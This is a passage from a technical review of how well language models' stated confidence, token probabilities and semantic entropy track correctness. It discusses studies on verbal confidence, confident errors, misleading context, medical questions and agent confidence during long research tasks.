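| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
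| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

By this standard, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did very badly. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash beat the constant forecast, and the other two models that had "failed" came within 0.01 of it. The constant forecast has an advantage, because setting it requires knowing the model's accuracy in advance.

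ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. Its Brier score was practically tied with that of Claude Opus 4.6, and the scores varied more than that between runs. But Claude reached the same score with more wrong answers, so its confidence must have been more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro make the point more clearly. Their accuracy was almost the same, yet Gemini's calibration error was twice as large. Newer models weren't always better either, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models. It put nearly all its answers either near 25% or above 80%.

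The human result comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, so it can't support a general comparison between people and models.

### Confidence in words

Models can also express confidence in phrases, but a phrase may not mean what a reader expects. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the probabilities that people attach to 115 expressions. They then fitted a separate value for each expression in a model's answers to best predict whether the answers were right. People put "very likely" at 0.85 and "I think" at 0.63. For GPT-4o on school science questions, the fitted values were 0.36 and 0.71, so an answer with "I think" was more likely to be right than one with "very likely".

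The fitted values probably aren't true probabilities. The lowest in the published list, for "likely", is exactly 0, and the highest, for "absolutely certain", is exactly 1, which suggests that the values were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The order of the phrases is more informative than the numbers.

This order affects how well the phrases separate correct answers from wrong ones. With the human meanings, GPT-4o's phrases ranked its answers to grade-school mathematics problems worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.41. The fitted meanings raised this to about 0.6. The human meanings still beat chance in seven of the eight combinations of model and test that Duan and colleagues tried, so the phrases contain some information even without the fitted meanings.

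### More confidence in "my" answer than in "yours"

Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models MMLU questions with a proposed answer. They presented the same question and answer in two versions, one with the answer in the model's own earlier turn and one with the answer supplied by the user. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model assigned to "true" when asked whether the answer was correct, a stated percentage, and a choice of phrase from "very low" to "very high".

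| Measure | Average increase for "own" answers, in points | Range over the six models | Average increase in ECE | Increase in confidence for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 | 7.0 to 31.2 | 0.098 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 1.5 to 35.4 | 0.179 | 11.2 |
| Choice of phrase | 26.8 | 2.5 to 46.1 | 0.261 | 22.2 |

The paper's summary figure of "up to 26%" is an average over the six models for the measure with the largest effect. On that measure, the increase reached 46 points for Qwen3 30B, while Llama 3.1 70B was barely affected.

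Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that when an answer appears in a model's own turn, the model treats this as evidence that it had good reason to give that answer. They therefore present the answer as the user's when asking the model for its confidence. This needs no retraining and reduced calibration error for every model they tested, though not always significantly.

The multiple-choice experiment probably makes the remedy look more effective than it is. The researchers inserted all four options in turn, so three out of four proposed answers were wrong, and almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. In normal use a model proposes the option it thinks best, and on an easy test, where models are often underconfident already, lower confidence could make calibration worse. The remedy also helped on tests without listed options, including grade-school mathematics,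 where calibration error was 0.08 to 0.14 lower on average. But a lot of overconfidence remained. Only one of the four options can be correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the total averaged between 198% and 315% when the answers were presented as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's.

This effect may also have influenced Michael and colleagues' results on HaluEval. In their prompt, they told the models that answers taken from the test were the models' own earlier answers. Claude Sonnet 4 stated an average confidence of 96% in these answers, but only 52% were right.

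### When wrong answers had higher confidence

Stated confidence can even be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026), six models were given three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness. They had to match the answers to the students who wrote them, aged 17, 28 and 45, and state their confidence in each match. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal and hedged of the three, and most of the models tended to attribute it to one of the adults.

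The accuracy and mean confidence below are from trials without a description of the texts' sources. The last two columns also include trials with other wordings of the task. A random match would be right a third of the time.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Standard deviation of confidence | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 7.0 points | +0.12 |
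| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 5.7 points | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 12.6 points | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 8.0 points | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 7.6 points | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 5.2 points | +0.02 |

Three of the six models were more confident when they were wrong. For GPT-4o, the correlation of −0.27 corresponds to confidence four to five points higher, on a scale of 100, for wrong answers than for right ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly, but its confidence in individual matches did not help distinguish the right ones from the wrong ones.

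The narrow spread of scores partly explains why the correlations are so weak. If a model is perfectly calibrated, with mean accuracy *p* and a standard deviation of confidence σ, the correlation between confidence and correctness is

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

If every stated probability is correct, confidence scores with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 25 points have a correlation of 0.51 with correctness. With DeepSeek V4's mean of 88% and standard deviation of 5.2 points, the correlation would be only 0.16. A near-zero correlation among bunched scores is therefore weak evidence about what the model could detect if it used more of the scale. Either way, scores that barely vary can't help a user much in choosing which answers to check. A narrow spread can't turn a positive relationship into a negative one, so the three negative correlations need another explanation.

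The task may explain the negative correlation. GPT-4o's 396 matches all concerned the same three texts. If a model is confident about a text it misreads and less sure about one it gets right, repeating the task will keep producing a negative correlation. The usual significance tests count each match as new evidence, which greatly overstates how much there is. One of the texts also runs against a stereotype, much like a trick question, and Lee had no human judges for comparison. The study shows that current models can be more confident when they are wrong than when they are right, but three texts on one topic are too few to show how often this happens.

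### Does longer reasoning improve stated confidence?

The advantage of reasoning models on LifeEval could come from many differences between the models. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, pairing six reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. Every model chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. The published results for two of them, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, are identical to the last digit, so one set was probably copied by mistake and the count may cover only five reasoning models.

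*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found more mixed results. Both studies included Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, so the table compares their results for this pair. Each cell gives the ordinary model's result first and the reasoning version's second.

| Study | Test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | TriviaQA (trivia) | 72%, 73% | 0.129, 0.042 | 0.77, 0.78 |
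| Yoon and colleagues | NonambigQA (facts) | 52%, 49% | 0.297, 0.195 | 0.72, 0.75 |
| Zeng and colleagues | AIME (competition mathematics) | 10%, 66% | 0.752, 0.240 | 0.70, 0.81 |
| Zeng and colleagues | FreshQA (recent facts) | 35%, 36% | 0.438, 0.483 | 0.73, 0.77 |
| Zeng and colleagues | SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 5%, 7% | 0.623, 0.702 | 0.62, 0.61 |

The large improvement in calibration on competition mathematics seems to come from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which gives about 85% before the reasoning training and 90% after. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that confidence came to track correctness more closely, because AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

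On TriviaQA, accuracy hardly changed, so the fall in ECE must reflect more realistic confidence. The ordinary model put more than 80% of its answers in the two highest confidence levels, while the reasoning version spread them more widely. Discrimination between correct and incorrect answers improved only slightly.

The opposite results for ECE on factual questions have several possible causes. SimpleQA is far harder than TriviaQA, and models are more overconfident on hard questions. Zeng and colleagues also left out questions that a model declined to answer. Qwen2.5-32B declined 2,492 times on the two fact tests, while its reasoning version declined only 76 times. On the questions that only the reasoning versions attempted, the Qwen reasoning version was right 3.7% of the time, with an ECE of 0.717. Excluding declined questions doesn't fully explain the result, because on questions that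 all the models answered, ECE still rose from 0.591 for the ordinary version to 0.640 for the reasoning version. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, was better calibrated on facts than its ordinary counterpart, but it also declined far less often.

Yoon and colleagues found more direct evidence that the reasoning itself matters. They stopped models at different points in their reasoning and made them answer immediately. Calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on in reasoning models, but not in ordinary models. Removing the parts where a model considered alternatives or went back over its work made calibration clearly worse. Telling a model to think about its confidence helped much less. Ordinary models' calibration also improved after they saw examples of this slower reasoning.

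Longer reasoning does not help by itself. Zeng and colleagues found that it was associated with lower accuracy and lower confidence, probably because hard questions lead to all three. Calibration barely changed with length up to about 10,000 tokens, then became slightly worse in the smaller models. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to standard improved its Brier score from 0.141 to 0.117, but the highest setting gave 0.121. The improvement from low to standard is larger than the typical variation between runs, while the difference between standard and high is well within it.

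### Answering or declining

A model that declines to answer also expresses doubt, without giving a number. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, on which a model may say that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, the testing firm where they work, publishes a "hallucination rate" from it. This is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining:

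$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{all questions} - \text{right answers}}$$

Artificial Analysis lists the lowest rate, 4%, for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium reasoning effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. When these models did not answer a question correctly, they gave a wrong answer about one time in 25 and otherwise declined to answer.

The hallucination rate measures a model's willingness to guess, and a perfectly calibrated model can have any rate from 0% to 100%. Suppose a model is certain of 60 answers out of 100, all of them correct, and has a 30% chance of being right on each of the other 40. If it declines those 40, its hallucination rate is 0%. If it answers them all, it gets 12 right and 28 wrong, and its rate is 100%. Its knowledge and confidence are the same in both cases, and only its rule for when to answer differs. Guessing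 also raises its accuracy from 60% to 72%.

The results fit this reading. The next lowest rate on the list, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, so a low rate doesn't require much knowledge. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and GPT-6.2 Astra has the second highest. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead in the overall score to a low hallucination rate, and OpenAI's and xAI's strong positions mainly to accuracy.

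That overall score adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. In the example, declining scores 60 and guessing scores 44. The score rewards a model for declining questions it would probably get wrong, but it also rises when the model knows more answers. To measure how well a model recognises what it doesn't know, researchers would also have to make it answer the questions it had declined and count how many it got right.

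## Wrong answers given with high certainty

A model that answers a question wrongly often gives a different answer when asked again. Sampling agreement uses this to detect errors, and semantic entropy applies the same idea to free text, where two answers can differ in wording but mean the same thing. But models repeat some wrong answers every time, and neither method can distinguish these from correct ones.

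### What semantic entropy detects

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). The method samples several answers to a question and compares them in pairs. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. Adding up the probabilities of the answers in a group gives the probability of that meaning, and the score is the entropy over the meanings:

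$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the question and *c* is a meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) also tried a version that needs no token probabilities, in which *p*(*c* | *x*) is the share of samples with that meaning. This version worked about as well.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning, so it can be low when the model is consistently wrong. "Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" gives the example of a question about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. The right answer is KRAS G12C, a mutated protein, but a model sometimes answers KRAS G12D. If six of ten samples mean G12C and four mean G12D, the semantic entropy is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.67. If all ten mean G12C, it is 0,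 even if each is worded differently. Counting each wording as a different answer would instead give an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30. If all ten samples mean G12D, the semantic entropy is also 0, although every answer is wrong.

The score depends only on how much the answers vary, so it can't detect an error that the model repeats. Farquhar and colleagues state that they designed the method for confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They did not design it for misconceptions learned from training data or for systematic failures of reasoning.

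Taking more samples doesn't help much. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, ten samples will all agree in about 60% of cases (0.95¹⁰). A thousand samples would reveal the other 5%, but the entropy would still be only about 0.20, the same as for a right answer that the model gives 95% of the time.

Many errors do vary, and semantic entropy ranks answers fairly well overall. Across 30 combinations of model and question set, its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that confabulations are a principal kind of error, because semantic entropy also beat a trained detector that could have found repeated errors. But the detector may have done worse for other reasons, and an AUROC of 0.79 is consistent with many errors being repeated. For example, if semantic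 entropy scored 0.90 on errors that vary and 0.50 on errors that repeat, an average of 0.79 would mean that more than a quarter of all errors were repeated.

Grouping answers by meaning can also go wrong. In one case, a model dated the launch of a British broadcaster's digital service to "1 October 1998" in some answers and "1998" in others. The method counted these as two different meanings, so it reported uncertainty even though the answers agreed.

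### Confident errors on questions the model could answer

A model might repeat a wrong answer because it never learned the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors that ignorance can't explain. They first found questions that each model could answer in TriviaQA and Natural Questions (a set of real Google searches). They gave the model three worked examples and had it answer each question six times, once with the most probable token at each step and five times with some randomness. They kept a question only if all six answers matched the reference exactly.

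Simhi and colleagues then put different text in front of the same questions. In the "child" prompt, the user mentions a big school project and asks for help with the tricky parts. In the "Alice-Bob" prompt, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, Bob is the weaker of two students taking a hard test. He needs only to pass, and is better off guessing than leaving a blank. The researchers counted an answer as an error if the reference answer didn't appear in its first ten tokens. To avoid counting right answers as errors, they discarded synonyms, near matches and missing answers, which removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors.

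They measured certainty in three ways. One was the probability of the answer's first token, after skipping lead-ins such as "The answer is". Another was the gap between that probability and the next highest one, and the last was semantic entropy over ten samples. For each measure, they chose the threshold that made the fewest mistakes if one assumes that right answers are certain and wrong ones are not:

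$$T^{*} = \arg\min_{t}\Bigl(\#\{\text{wrong answers with } C > t\} + \#\{\text{right answers with } C < t\}\Bigr)$$

*C* is the certainty score, with semantic entropy reversed so that higher values mean more certainty. The threshold was calculated on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Right answers were far more common in the full data, so a threshold calculated on all of it would have been lower, to avoid classing right answers as uncertain, and more errors would have counted as certain.

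Between 10% and 40% of wrong answers had certainty above the threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the certainty measure. For Mistral 7B on TriviaQA with the child prompt, about 20% of wrong answers had a first-token probability above the threshold of 0.5.

These percentages are shares of errors, and errors were rare. With that prompt, Mistral got 691 questions wrong and 18,916 right, an error rate of 3.5%. A fifth of 691 is about 140 confident errors, or 0.7% of all questions. If only half of the right answers were above the threshold, about 1.4% of the confident answers were wrong. Confident answers were still more likely to be right, but anyone who checked only the uncertain answers would have missed one error in five.

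Post-training made Mistral more certain of its errors. About 20% of Mistral's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while for Mistral-Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. Gemma 2 27B was about as certain of its errors as the smaller Gemma 2 9B, or slightly more so.

Errors from base models can count as highly certain even at fairly low probabilities. Simhi and colleagues list one high-certainty error from each of six models. The first-token probabilities are 0.31, 0.42 and 0.49 for the three base models, and 0.89, 0.98 and 0.99 for the three instruction-tuned models, which most people would call certain.

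Two of these six errors are defensible answers. Gemma answered "species richness" when asked for the measure of the number of different species in an area. That is the usual scientific term, but the reference answer was "biodiversity". Gemma-Instruct answered Molly Parker, from the 2018 remake, when asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, while the reference answer was June Lockhart, from the original series.

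Marking right answers as wrong could inflate the share of confident errors, because models tend to give right answers confidently. In a follow-up study, *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) checked 40 apparent errors by hand and found that one was correct. If 2.5% of all apparent errors are correct answers, and the model gave all of these confidently, they would make up an eighth of the confident errors when 20% of apparent errors are confident. Most of the confident errors would remain after removing them.

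### The same questions under different prompts

When a confidence score is noisy, some errors will land above any threshold by chance. To test whether the confident errors were due only to chance, Simhi and colleagues compared them between the child and Alice-Bob prompts. They divided the number of questions with confident errors under both prompts by the number with a confident error under at least one. A value of 28%, for example, means that if each prompt produced 100 confident errors, about 44 were on the same questions.

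With certainty measured by first-token probability, the overlap was 18% to 36%, compared with 3% to 13% for random sets of errors of the same size. With semantic entropy, it was 7% to 27%, compared with 3% to 11% for random sets. The confident errors therefore weren't random noise.

Simhi and colleagues also argue that these errors are distinct from others, but the evidence for that is weaker. They ran the same comparison on the errors with the lowest first-token probability, which recurred too:

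| Model | Questions | Overlap of least certain errors | Overlap of certain errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 18% | 27% |
| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 23% | 28% |
| Gemma 2 9B | TriviaQA | 19% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | TriviaQA | 10% | 19% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | TriviaQA | 14% | 36% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | TriviaQA | 19% | 36% |

A model's certainty about a given question seems to be fairly stable across prompts, whether it is high or low. This stability accounts for most of the recurrence of confident errors in the base models. In all three instruction-tuned models, confident errors recurred at least about twice as often as the least certain errors, so the case for treating confident errors as a separate group is stronger for those models.

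A model that declines to answer when its certainty is below a threshold will still make these errors, because they are by definition above it. Simhi and colleagues had more success with a detector that uses the model's internal activations.

### Would ordinary prompts cause the same errors?

*HACK* largely answers the objection that Simhi and colleagues wrote their prompts to induce mistakes, with Alice-Bob in particular encouraging poor answers. It includes 56 prompts modelled on ordinary requests and on standard advice for writing prompts, and human raters found them neutral. With a subset of these, models still gave wrong answers to 4% to 5% of the TriviaQA questions they could otherwise answer correctly, and 7% to 11% of such questions from Natural Questions. Alice-Bob raised these rates only to 4% to 6% and 9% to 14%. Even prompts that asked for strict accuracy produced errors. For example,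 Mistral placed the Java Trench in the Pacific instead of the Indian Ocean after being told to keep to the facts.

The share of these errors that were certain was also similar, at 9% to 43%. The table gives the averages over the ordinary prompts for four of the models:

| Model | TriviaQA, first-token probability | TriviaQA, semantic entropy | Natural Questions, first-token probability | Natural Questions, semantic entropy |
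|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 11% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 27% | 15% | 30% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 22% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 25% | 21% | 29% | 24% |

The objection therefore only slightly weakens the finding that confident errors exist and the estimate of their share. It casts more doubt on the error rates, because the researchers gave the models three worked examples when testing their knowledge but only one in the later prompts. Some errors may come from having fewer examples rather than from the new wording.

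Semantic entropy usually gives lower shares than first-token probability, and it is safer to rely on where the two differ. The gap probably arises because the first token's probability can be high even when the rest of the answer is uncertain. For example, a model might give "Adam" a high probability as the first word but split the probability of the next word between "Smith" and "Levine". *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to illustrate a common kind of error, in which the first token fits the right answer but the continuation doesn't.

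### Larger and newer models

The models in these studies are small and date from 2024, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Yeom and colleagues provide some evidence on the effect of size, having tested instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. They looked at errors in which the possible first tokens of the right answer had a combined probability of at least 0.2, but the model began with a different token.

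In one case, where the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, the model split its probability among several correct first tokens, with 0.244 on "Saint", 0.131 on "C" and 0.115 on "St". Together with smaller variants, these came to 0.501. But the model output "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, because it was the most probable single token at 0.312. Sampling would expose this sort of error, since about half of the samples would start correctly.

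In instruction-tuned models, the average probability of the wrong token rose with model size, from 0.31 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the Llama models. In base models of the same sizes, it stayed near 0.30. This suggests that post-training matters more than size alone, as in Simhi and colleagues' comparison of Mistral with Mistral-Instruct.

This evidence is limited because these cases made up only 3% to 10% of all errors, and the largest Qwen model came from an older generation than the smaller ones. The average of 0.57 is also well short of near-certainty. The larger models made fewer errors overall, so users could encounter confident errors less often even if the models were more confident in the errors they did make.

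Yeom and colleagues also report that models gave substantial probability to the right answer in 16% to 47% of errors, a share that rose with model size. This is a different quantity from Simhi and colleagues' 10% to 40%, because the model could have had low confidence in the wrong answer. The share may also overstate what the models knew. If the right answer is "Adam Smith", for example, the probability of "Adam" counts towards it even if the model was going to write "Adam Levine".

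*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* found that newer models stated high confidence in most of their wrong answers. Judging by stated confidence, then, models newer than those Simhi and colleagues tested still make confident errors, but how often they do so on questions they can otherwise answer is an open question.

### False answers learned in training

Simhi and colleagues wanted to study errors that a lack of knowledge couldn't explain, so they left out every question that a model couldn't answer, including those on which it had learned something false. The 10% to 40% figure is therefore not an estimate for all errors.

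*HACK* excludes many more wrong answers than it studies. Llama 3.1 8B answered 15,829 TriviaQA questions correctly six times out of six, then got about 5% of them, or roughly 800, wrong with ordinary prompts. The design leaves out another 7,356 questions that the model never answered correctly, about nine times the number it got wrong with ordinary prompts. On Natural Questions the ratio was about 20 to one. If the model was certain of more than half of its answers to the excluded questions, the overall share of errors made with high certainty would be higher than any Simhi and colleagues report. The share could be much lower if the model was mostly guessing.

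Llama gave a mix of right and wrong answers, as in the sotorasib example, on only 3% of the TriviaQA questions, and the other models were similar. This may be partly because the answers were sampled with little randomness. On the 31% of questions that Llama never got right, it may have given the same wrong answer all six times or several different ones. Semantic entropy would detect the errors only if the answers differed.

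### Misleading context

A model can also repeat a wrong answer it has just read. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) took 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, with their supporting passages, and had a language model write versions of the passages that contained plausible falsehoods. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered each question 15 times each with no passage, the true passage and the false passage.

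The share of right answers per question moved towards 100% with the true passage and towards zero with the false one. With the false passage, the model answered many questions wrong nearly every time. A method that looks for variation between samples will find little if the model keeps copying the same false statement.

Zhou, Medina and Chawla then examined the questions that a model answered mostly correctly with no passage but mostly incorrectly with the false passage. Uncertainty stayed low on these questions. In an opening example, Qwen2.5-7B named Joe Biden as president of the United States when given no context. When given context stating that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it answered with that name, and the score for the chosen token was higher.

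Their uncertainty measure isn't the same as low token probability, however. It uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. If the *K* highest logits are *a*₁ to *a*ₖ, the uncertainty of a token is

$$\mathrm{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k + 1)}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit lowers this measure but leaves all the token probabilities unchanged. With two logits of 20 and 10, the uncertainty is 2/32, or 0.063. With 40 and 30, it is 2/72, or 0.028, although the two tokens have the same probabilities as before. A higher logit in the example therefore doesn't prove that the model gave its answer a higher probability.

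The model's confidence may also have been justified, because someone who supplies a passage usually wants an answer based on it, and the model may have been right about what the passage said. The answer still misleads a user who wants the truth.

### Medical questions without a right answer

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) studied model confidence on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The paper describes its experiments as tests of missing clinical information, but none of them removed any facts about the patients.

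In one experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues added warnings of increasing strength, up to a note that the information might be insufficient for a definite diagnosis. Average stated confidence fell only from 81% to 80% for GPT-5 and from 91% to 90% for GPT-4o, and the largest drop among the five models was four points. They interpret this as a failure to take in signs of uncertainty. But the questions were as complete as before and accuracy stayed about the same, so a well-calibrated model should have ignored the warnings.

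The other, more informative experiment replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted any other choice as wrong. In each cell below, the first figure is for the original questions and the second is for the altered ones. The last column is the published rate of confident errors divided by the rate of all errors.

| Model | Average confidence | Wrong answers | Wrong answers with confidence above 80% |
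|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81%, 69% | 17%, 81% | 20%, 23% |
| GPT-4o | 91%, 86% | 22%, 62% | 83%, 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 90%, 87% | 29%, 63% | 84%, 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91%, 97% | 25%, 84% | 89%, 98% |
| Mistral 7B | 99%, 100% | 50%, 76% | 99%, 100% |

The second error rate for Llama is based on the assumption that every answer other than the "insufficient information" option was wrong. The paper gives an error rate of 80%, which can't be right because it also reports confident errors on 83% of the questions.

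Confidence fell far less than accuracy, and it even rose for the two small open models. GPT-5 did best. It chose a wrong option more often than GPT-4o did, but fewer than a quarter of its wrong answers had confidence above 80%, compared with more than two thirds of GPT-4o's. Checking every answer with confidence of 80% or lower would have caught most of GPT-5's errors but missed most of GPT-4o's. When the right option was removed, the share of errors that were confident fell for both GPT-4o models, but they made so many more errors that confident errors still became more common.

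The replacement option described the situation poorly. The question still contained enough information to determine the diagnosis, but the right diagnosis was missing from the list, so "None of the above" would have been accurate. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) offered an option with that meaning when it removed the right answer, and a "not enough information" option when it removed the context. It also told models that one option covered such cases and let them reason before answering. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the appropriate option on about 80 of 100 questions in each version, while none of the models in Tahermazandarani and colleagues' test did so on more than 38%. The newer model, the clearer options and the hint could all have contributed to the difference.

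Llama's token probabilities may have shown uncertainty that its stated confidence did not. On the altered questions, its stated confidence averaged 97%, but the probability of the letter it chose averaged 28%, close to the 25% of a random pick among four options. For GPT-4o, the two averages were 86% and 88%, so token probabilities would not have shown more uncertainty.

### Asking a different model

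If one model keeps giving the same wrong answer, a model with different training might not. Simhi and colleagues mention existing methods that estimate uncertainty by comparing answers from several models. In the sotorasib example, ten samples that all mean G12D have a semantic entropy of 0. Replacing five of them with samples from a model that always answers G12C raises the entropy to ln 2, or about 0.69. At least one of the models must be wrong, but the entropy doesn't show which.

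Checking one model's answers against another's works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. *HACK* compared pairs of models from Mistral, Llama and Gemma under the same kind of prompt, on questions that both models in a pair could answer. Both models missed 9% to 16% of the questions that at least one of them missed. If each model made 100 errors, the pair would share 17 to 28 of them, so the second model would be right on most of the questions where the first went wrong.

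The errors still overlapped more than they would by chance. The error rates were about 5% on TriviaQA and 10% on Natural Questions, so if the models erred independently, one would miss only about 5 or 10, respectively, of every 100 questions the other missed. Some of the excess may come from questions with poor reference answers, which could cause both models' correct answers to be marked wrong. Two models can also give different wrong answers to the same question, and comparing them would still show that at least one is wrong.

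False alarms limit the benefit too. Suppose the first model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong and are repeated whenever the model is asked again. The second model makes 25 of the same errors, so disagreement between the models reveals the other 75. If the second model is wrong on 10% of the 900 questions that the first got right, it also raises 90 false alarms. A person would have to check 165 answers to find 75 errors. That is far better than checking at random, but a less accurate second model would add more false alarms.

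The low overlap also applies only to questions that both models could answer. The sets of questions they knew overlapped by about 82% on TriviaQA and 64% on Natural Questions. Combined with the share of questions each model knew, these figures imply that when one model couldn't reliably answer a question, the other could only about a fifth of the time on TriviaQA and a tenth of the time on Natural Questions. When neither could, a second model would expose an error only by giving a different wrong answer. If both had learned the same misconception from similar training data, they would agree, and the false answer would look more reliable.

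## Confidence of agents on long research and coding tasks

An agent on a long task gets feedback that a model answering a single question does not, such as whether a search finds a relevant page or a program crashes. The agent's confidence could therefore become more accurate as it works, perhaps early enough to stop a failing run before it uses up its budget. SAUP scored only finished runs, and the HotpotQA runs in which Lin and colleagues asked for forecasts lasted at most six steps. Two experiments from 2026 tracked confidence during much longer tasks.

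### Good ranking at the end, poor ranking halfway

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, recorded the confidence that five models stated at every step of research runs with up to 80 tool calls. The models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and ranged from 27 billion to a trillion parameters. They could search Google and read web pages. The 646 questions came from BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, and the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam. BrowseComp asks for obscure facts that must be worked out from several interrelated clues. Each model attempted every question eight times.

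The table shows how well stated confidence separated successful runs from failed ones. Each AUROC is an average over the three tests and covers runs of at least 11 steps.

| Model | 20% of the run | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
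| Kimi K2.6 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

Confidence stated at the end of a run had a mean AUROC of 0.85, and at least 0.74 for every combination of model and test. The best score based on token probabilities was the highest entropy of any token in the run, with a mean AUROC of about 0.70. Agreement among the eight attempts came closer to stated confidence, and on Humanity's Last Exam it did better than stated confidence for both models that Li and colleagues checked. However, measuring agreement requires eight full runs.

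Halfway through a run, no signal had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and at 90% all were still below 0.70. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the latest value raised the halfway figure only to 0.62. Combining five signals in a trained classifier didn't help either.

A live monitor couldn't use these percentages, because a run's total length is known only once it ends. It could count the steps the agent had taken, which the percentages leave out. In Lin and colleagues' household tasks, the step number predicted success better than the agent's own forecasts did.

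The wording of the prompt could also explain some of the weakness. In the main experiment, the prompt asked how likely the current step was to produce useful information, not how likely the final answer was to be right. Li and colleagues also tried two prompts that asked for the chance that continuing along the current path would lead to the right answer. They tested these with Qwen3.5-122B on the two BrowseComp tests and found the same pattern. But even these prompts asked about the current path, and an agent can leave that path and still succeed.

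### Abandoned lines of search

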